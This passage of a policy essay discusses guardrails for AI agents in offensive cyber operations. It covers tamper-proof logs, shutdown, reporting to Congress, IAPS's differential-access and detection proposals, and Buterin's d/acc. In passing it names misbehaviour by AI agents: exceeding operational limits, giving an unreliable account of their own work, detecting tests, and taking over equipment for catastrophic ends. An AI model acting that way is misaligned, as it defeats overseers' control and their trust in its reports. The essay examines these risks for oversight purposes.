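4. Make sure operators can restrict it or shut it down, and train them to do so.
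5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter.
6. Limit the targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Impose stronger penalties on companies that break their contracts or act negligently when they use AI.
8. Require stricter reporting, including to Congress, when an operation exceeds its limits.

The logs would help most with checking the work afterwards, because officials would no longer have to rely on the agent's own account. Monitoring and shutdown are harder in a secret operation, since both require contact with the agent. Tests in simulated networks are less informative if the model detects it is being tested. None of the eight guardrails requires a person to approve each new machine, so an agent could still make that decision alone. The article recommends a precautionary approach for now, with changes to the guardrails if methods of controlling agents improve.

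IAPS researchers Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) also recommend AI for work inside the defender's own network. They want governments and companies to make detecting AI attackers a strategic priority, citing research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could make attackers much less likely to succeed. They propose using AI to sort and interpret security alerts, and setting up decoys to attract AI attackers and record their methods. An AI could do both jobs without entering anyone else's machine.

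IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends "differential access", which means using access to AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote lower-risk capabilities widely, control the distribution of medium-risk ones and give the riskiest only to selected defenders. The ability to break into servers would presumably belong in the most restricted group. But like OpenAI's customer checks, restricting access does little about a model that exceeds its limits while working for an honest user.

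Access can also go to the wrong defenders. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that the launch partners of Glasswing, Anthropic's access program, include 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved. An article in Lawfare argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into better protection for the organizations that need it most. A small hospital, for example, probably needs help installing patches more than it needs a model that writes exploits.

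Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, starts from the technology instead of the user. His late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism" responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) develops the essay's idea of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, and that keep people safe even if the wrong people or AIs are in charge.

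Tools that repair software or detect intruders do fairly well by this standard, because they help defenders more than criminals. An agent that breaks into servers does badly, because it would be just as useful to a criminal. Buterin also prefers AI tools that respond to people over highly autonomous agents.

Buterin and IAPS partly disagree about control. IAPS would restrict the riskiest capabilities to selected defenders, while Buterin warns that the people who hold central control are often dangerous themselves. His worry is reasonable for a small group of companies with models that can break into almost anything. But spreading those models widely would give them to criminals too, so his approach suits patching and detection better than break-ins.

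AI safety researchers argue that if superintelligent AI is only about six years away, promoting good technologies may not be enough, and governments may also have to slow down dangerous ones. Buterin takes this criticism particularly seriously and, in response, discusses making users, deployers and developers liable for harm. He also suggests holding equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment to do something catastrophic, which would give them a reason to secure it. But this could punish victims of an attack, such as someone whose old router was hacked.

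He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries and companies that work closely with them from any safety rules they pass. This concern applies more to break-ins than to most defensive work, because the organizations allowed to break in are mainly governments and their contractors.
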